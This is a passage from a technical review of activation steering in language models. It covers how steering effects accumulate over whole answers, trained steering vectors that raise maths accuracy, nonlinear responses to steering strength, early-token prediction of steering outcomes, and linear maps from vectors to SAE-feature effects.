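Pinto also tried to predict the shift from Billa's measures, adapting A_lin to use refusal and compliance words. When each of four model families was left out in turn, A_lin did far worse than guessing the average (R² = −313), while λ did well (R² = 0.91). Billa designed neither measure for this purpose, and four families are too few to trust λ's result. Pinto's own predictor reached an R² of 0.999 on the same four families, but it then predicted that the midpoint would rise in Gemma-3-12B, where it fell by more than a third.

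## From the next token to the whole answer

Pinto's agent prompts changed a vector's effect by changing the text around the steered tokens. Steering also changes that text, because every token a steered model writes becomes input for the next one. A forecast can therefore be right about the next token but wrong about the whole answer. No single token corresponds to solving a problem correctly, asking a clarifying question or writing exactly three bullet points, so a next-token forecast can't directly predict these behaviors.

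### How one push adds up over an answer

The simplest case is again a vector added after the last layer of a model without normalisation. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(α uₜ · d) and divides it by Z(c), the factor that makes the probabilities after the text c sum to 1. Multiplying over the tokens y₁, …, yₙ of a whole answer gives

P_α(answer) / P(answer) = exp(α × sum of the projected scores of y₁, …, yₙ) / [Z(c₁) × … × Z(cₙ)],

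where cₛ is the prompt followed by all the tokens before yₛ. Given the answer, the numerator needs only the vocabulary projection. The denominator needs the model's own next-token probabilities at every step, so even here an analyst has to run the model on an answer to find out how much more likely steering makes it. When the vector enters at an earlier layer, it also changes the keys and values that later positions read, and the pushes at different positions start to interact.

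Small increases in a word's probability add up over a long text. If steering raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 percent at each of 200 positions, the chance that the word appears at least once rises from 18 to 45 percent. Once the word has appeared, it is part of the model's context, and language models tend to repeat words they have just used. For example, suppose a word's log-odds start at −4, steering adds 2, and each recent occurrence adds 1. Steering then raises the word's probability from 2 to 12 percent, and one recent occurrence raises it further to 27 percent.

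| Recent occurrences | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 88% |

Without steering, the text will rarely contain enough recent occurrences to reach the last row. With steering, it may reach that row within a few sentences and then stay there. This can happen even though the steering strength stays constant and a forecast of 12 percent for the first token would have been exactly right.

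### Vectors trained to improve reasoning

Mathematical reasoning is a useful test because success depends on the whole answer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only one steering vector per layer can match the maths performance of models fully fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The paper takes this as evidence that such fine-tuning mostly amplifies skills the model already has.

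*Small Vectors, Big Effects* separates the layers' effects by training one vector at a time with everything else frozen. Training sampled 16 answers to each problem, checked the final results automatically, and adjusted the vector to make the better answers more likely. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six maths benchmarks with answers sampled at temperature 1. Layers are numbered from 0.

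| What is trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Part of these gains comes from making the output less random. The untrained models already score 24.8 and 21.5 percent when they always take their most likely token. With tokens chosen this way, the last-layer vector still adds 13.9 points in Qwen, but only 0.1 in Llama.

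**The last layer.** No later layer responds to this vector, so the vocabulary projection should describe it well, and in Qwen it does. The top token is "To", with a cosine of 0.37 between the vector and that token's unembedding row. The researchers then measured the change in next-token probabilities on 256 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the first token of the answer, although the vector was present at every position. Steering rescales probabilities that the model already assigns, and "To" is a plausible word at the start of a solution but almost nowhere else. If steering multiplies a token's odds by 20, a probability of 20 percent becomes 83 percent, while a probability of one in a million remains negligible.

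Next, the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The token changed the rest of the answer, probably because it tends to begin sentences such as "To solve this problem, we need to". An analyst with only the weights could have predicted the token, but the projection gives no indication that "To" would raise a maths score by ten points.

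In Llama, the projection ranks a form of "final" first and "Step" second, but "Step" gained most at the start of answers. The two cosines are nearly equal (0.12 and 0.11), and how much a token gains also depends on how likely it was before the intervention.

In Qwen, moving the vector one layer earlier, to the penultimate layer, raises accuracy from 29.4 to 36.9 percent. To find out how, the researchers inserted the vector at different points in the one remaining block. When they added it after the whole block, where it could affect only the readout, it still helped, but less. When they added it after attention and before the MLP, more than half of the gain remained. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head made little difference.

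The rest of the gain came through the values of a single head. Attention averages values across positions with weights that sum to 1, so adding the same vector s to every position changes the head's output by

s W_V W_O,

wherever the head attends. Here W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Apart from normalisation, this is a fixed vector that an analyst can compute from the weights. In effect, the head adds a second constant vector just before the MLP, and a vector trained directly at that point did about as well, with 38.8 percent. The MLP's response still depends on the text. On sample passages, steering favoured "calculations" over "solution", which may discourage the model from finishing too soon, and promoted line breaks and the marks that begin comments in Python code. In Llama, no single head accounted for the effect.

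The best single-layer results come from the middle of the network, where the mechanism is least clear. The researchers tested whether an early vector simply travels forward and becomes the vector that training would have found at a later layer. To do this, they measured how each vector changed the stream at every later layer. In Qwen, the change stayed close to a common direction at the next layer, with cosines of at least 0.8, and then became more dependent on the text. For the first layer's vector, the average cosine with the common direction fell to 0.31 at layer 25 and recovered to 0.57 at the end. The changes had almost nothing in common with the later layers' own trained vectors, with cosines mostly below 0.1 from the middle of the network onwards for the first layer's vector.

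By the end of the network, the vectors at all layers before the last produced very similar average changes, with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.9, even though comparing the vectors themselves by cosine might have suggested that they do unrelated things. When projected onto the vocabulary, this shared direction points away from Korean, Chinese, Thai and Arabic tokens, with cosines as low as −0.6. The researchers suggest that such tokens are harmful when the problem is in English. The projection is easy to interpret here only because they had already run the model and recorded what arrived at the last layer. It also describes an average, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from avoiding those tokens.

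In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached about 21 percent, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5 and 38.2 percent. Depth alone would not have predicted this drop. The normalisation step at the start of layer 25 caused it, and a vector trained just after that step did almost as well as layer 25's own.

The vectors' effects also varied between closely related models. The vectors trained for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. For the 7B models the figure was 55 percent, and the vectors trained for the maths version slightly lowered the instruction-tuned model's accuracy.

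### What changes as the push grows

Training fixed the strength of all these vectors. When an experimenter chooses the strength, the effect on the text can stay flat, rise, reverse or break down. The straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured held only within a model's ordinary range of activations, and steering usually pushes activations outside that range.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that steering may greatly increase the probability of a concept's tokens but leave them too unlikely to be sampled, so the effect can look flat when it isn't. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.1 percent has become a hundred times as likely, but a few dozen short completions will rarely contain it. As α increases further, the concept seems to appear suddenly, even though the probability of its tokens has been rising all along.

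The network can also be insensitive to small changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, changed only the last token's state after the first layer, moving it gradually from its value in one prompt to its value in another. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very", the output barely moved at first, changed abruptly around the middle, and then barely moved again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

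A derivative taken on one of these plateaus would badly underestimate the effect of a push that crosses the boundary, and the plateau's width depends on the starting state. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures this width by moving each state towards a random one until the output at layer 11 has changed by a fixed distance. It is unclear how much this matters for steering. Janiak and colleagues moved between two states that the model produces, whereas a steering vector may push the state outside that range. The jump was also smoother at layer 7 than after the first layer, and Gemma, which many of the steering studies use, was an exception to the pattern.

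Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, in an idealised model, that tokens outside the target concept peak in probability at a lower intervention strength than tokens inside it. This leaves a useful range of strengths in which the concept's tokens are still becoming more likely while the others are becoming less likely. The peaks differ between prompts, so no single strength is best for all of them. The researchers suggest finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps prediction error acceptable, which narrows the search but still requires running the model.

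The theory treats a concept as a set of tokens that no other concept shares, which suits "joy" better than correct reasoning. It also concludes that steering necessarily harms performance, but only in the sense of raising prediction error on the training text. Prediction error did rise on a million tokens of web text as α moved away from 0 in either direction. But the reasoning vectors nearly tripled Qwen's maths accuracy, so steering can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text and much better at a task.

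Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give examples of the other shapes. They steered Qwen3-1.7B along one SAE feature at a time, using vectors of length one, at strengths up to about two thirds of the stream's average length. The table gives the share of answers that contained philosophical vocabulary when they steered one feature, and the share that contained a disclaimer about being an AI when they steered another.

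| Feature and measure | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22082, philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| 26221, AI disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The first feature behaved much as a simple forecast would suggest. Half of its prompts were requests such as one for a tomato soup recipe, and at +500 nearly all the answers mentioned something philosophical. For the second feature, disclaimers became rarer in both directions, although any forecast proportional to α predicts opposite changes for d and −d. At +500, the contemplative voice described earlier had replaced many of the disclaimers.

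That reversal happens partly because the answers break down. A standard check for runaway repetition, which flags very short outputs and words or characters repeated many times in a row, caught none of the 96 answers at +500. But their vocabulary was less than half as varied as without steering, and only 12 passed a stricter test that ruled out any repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 without steering. In a third feature, a similar fall at +1,000 was entirely due to breakdown, as 89 percent of the answers were loops or jumbled words. Researchers who rely on the standard check could easily mistake this damage for a change of topic or tone.

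The best evidence for a true reversal comes from Gemma-2-2B. Steering a disclaimer feature to −200 lowered the disclaimer rate from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share of answers in which the model wrote as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. The text remained about as varied as before. Such cases may be rare, since a search through 50 features in Qwen found no other reversals that stayed coherent.

The feedback described at the start of this section could produce loops at moderate strengths. At extreme strengths, the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived makes loops unavoidable. If the next-token distribution no longer depends on the preceding text, a model that always takes the most likely token will repeat the same token forever.

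Pushes of similar length can do different kinds of damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that they could suppress any one of three Qwen features at −500 without spoiling a recipe. When they suppressed all three together, some recipes kept their layout but contained nonsense entries such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". A strict search found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed a similar distance in random directions. Five other sets of three features, matched for length and for how nearly perpendicular they were, never produced it. An analyst who forecast the effect of each feature separately and added up the results would have missed this damage, even though the features' decoder vectors overlap little.

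### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

If strength, prompt and direction interact in this way, it makes sense to begin the answer and check how the steering is going. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tests this idea on 1.4 million answers, generated by combining 150 concepts, 50 prompts, two kinds of steering vector and up to 45 strengths in three small models. A language model judged whether each answer lacked the concept (under-steering), expressed it while still addressing the prompt (success), or had become incoherent (over-steering).

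In every model, the success rate rose and then fell as the intervention got stronger, but the range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts. Across all strengths, only 11 to 23 percent of attempts succeeded. Surface features of the text were the hardest targets, even though they are closest to individual tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, difference-of-means vectors succeeded 12 percent of the time for surface features such as emojis or a set number of bullet points, compared with 30 percent for tone and approach, such as sarcasm or giving a warning. Many of the surface features require the model to keep count or to do something once and then stop, and a constant intervention is poorly suited to that.

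The predictor, SteerBoost, uses up to six steered tokens. It runs the model again on the same text without steering and compares the steered and unsteered hidden states at several layers. It records how far the state has moved, whether it has moved along the steering vector, and how both change from token to token. A set of decision trees then predicts one of the three outcomes. The researchers trained the trees on 120 concepts and tested them on the other 30.

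The table shows macro-F1 for the unseen concepts. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each outcome, then averages over the three outcomes. A predictor that always gave the same answer could score at most 33. The predictor in the second column uses only the vector's length and the steering strength, so it needs no hidden states from the answer it predicts.

| Model and type of vector | Length and strength only | State comparisons at each token | All measurements |
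|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, difference of means | 56.2 | 72.4 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, difference of means | 52.0 | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, difference of means | 64.1 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained probe | 59.5 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained probe | 50.3 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained probe | 57.6 | 65.1 | 65.5 |

Starting the answer therefore adds about 8 to 17 points to a forecast based on length and strength. This is the clearest measurement here of what a short run gains over static numbers, but the static forecast is weak because it leaves out the vocabulary projection and the vector's relation to the model's weights, which might have closed part of the gap. Even the static forecast depends on a large set of labelled steering experiments. For concepts that appeared in training, where repeated steering had already mostly shown which strengths work, length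 and strength alone did almost as well as all the predictors together in Llama, with 78.1 against 79.6 for difference-of-means vectors.

With difference-of-means vectors, the first two tokens carried more than three quarters of the predictive information. The direction in which the state moved mattered more than the distance. SteerBoost correctly classified 87 to 93 percent of over-steered answers but misclassified 20 to 37 percent of successfully steered answers as under-steered, probably because a clarifying question or a closing phrase may not appear until long after the sixth token.

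Predicting success shortens the search for a strength that works. With difference-of-means vectors, the researchers ranked the strengths by their predicted chance of success and generated full answers for up to 20 of them. This found a working strength about 98 percent as often as trying every strength did, with about 11 percent of the generated tokens. It used about 40 percent of the tokens needed to try strengths in increasing order and stop at the first success.

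### Learning a map from vectors to text

SteerBoost predicts whether a chosen target will appear, but not what else the vector will do. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, had earlier measured these broader effects by describing generated text with SAE features. They steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, generated text, and ran that text back through the model up to the same layer. They defined a vector's effect as the change in each feature's average activation compared with text generated without steering. This describes how the output changed even when no single token identifies the change.

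They generated 896 texts of 32 tokens for each of about 16,000 features, or about 470 million tokens in all. One feature fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, much as the "primary" feature produced "school". Steering with another feature, which fires on "say", made a feature for "hello" more active. However, the month feature had its largest effect on a feature that is active on 45 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning, so these descriptions are not always informative.

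Chalnev and colleagues then looked for a way to predict such effects without generating new text. They measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, taken from a larger SAE at the same layer, and fitted a linear map:

predicted effects = xM + b.

Here x is the steering vector, M is a matrix with one column for each SAE feature, and b is the part of the effect common to all the vectors. To make the measurements comparable, they scaled each vector until it raised the model's prediction error by 0.5.

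Once M exists, a forecast for a new vector takes a single matrix multiplication, about as little compute as a vocabulary projection. The Jacobian lens also reduces the rest of the model to one matrix per layer, but it averages the effects of very small pushes. M comes from pushes strong enough to change the text, and it includes the feedback from each sampled token to the next, which is information that neither the weights nor the Jacobians contain.

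The map also works in reverse. To target feature j, Chalnev and colleagues start from its column M_j, which is the direction that raises the feature's predicted effect fastest, and subtract a direction associated with the common effect b:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖.

They compared these vectors with two alternatives on nine topics, using a score that multiplies how well the text covers the topic by how coherent it is. At each method's best strength, the targeted vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for differences of means and 0.13 for plain decoder vectors. The targeted vectors did best on seven of the nine topics. For London, the scores were 0.54, 0.05 and 0.01 respectively, and the plain decoder vector did not produce mentions of London even at high strengths. These results show that the map is good enough to design vectors with, but they are only indirect evidence of how accurately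 it predicts the effects of vectors chosen in other ways.

The map is also linear, so doubling x doubles xM, and it cannot represent an effect that rises and then falls. For the wedding topic, the behaviour score peaked at about 0.75 and then declined as the strength increased. For London it kept rising above 0.9, but beyond a strength of 160 the model wrote about little except fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city.
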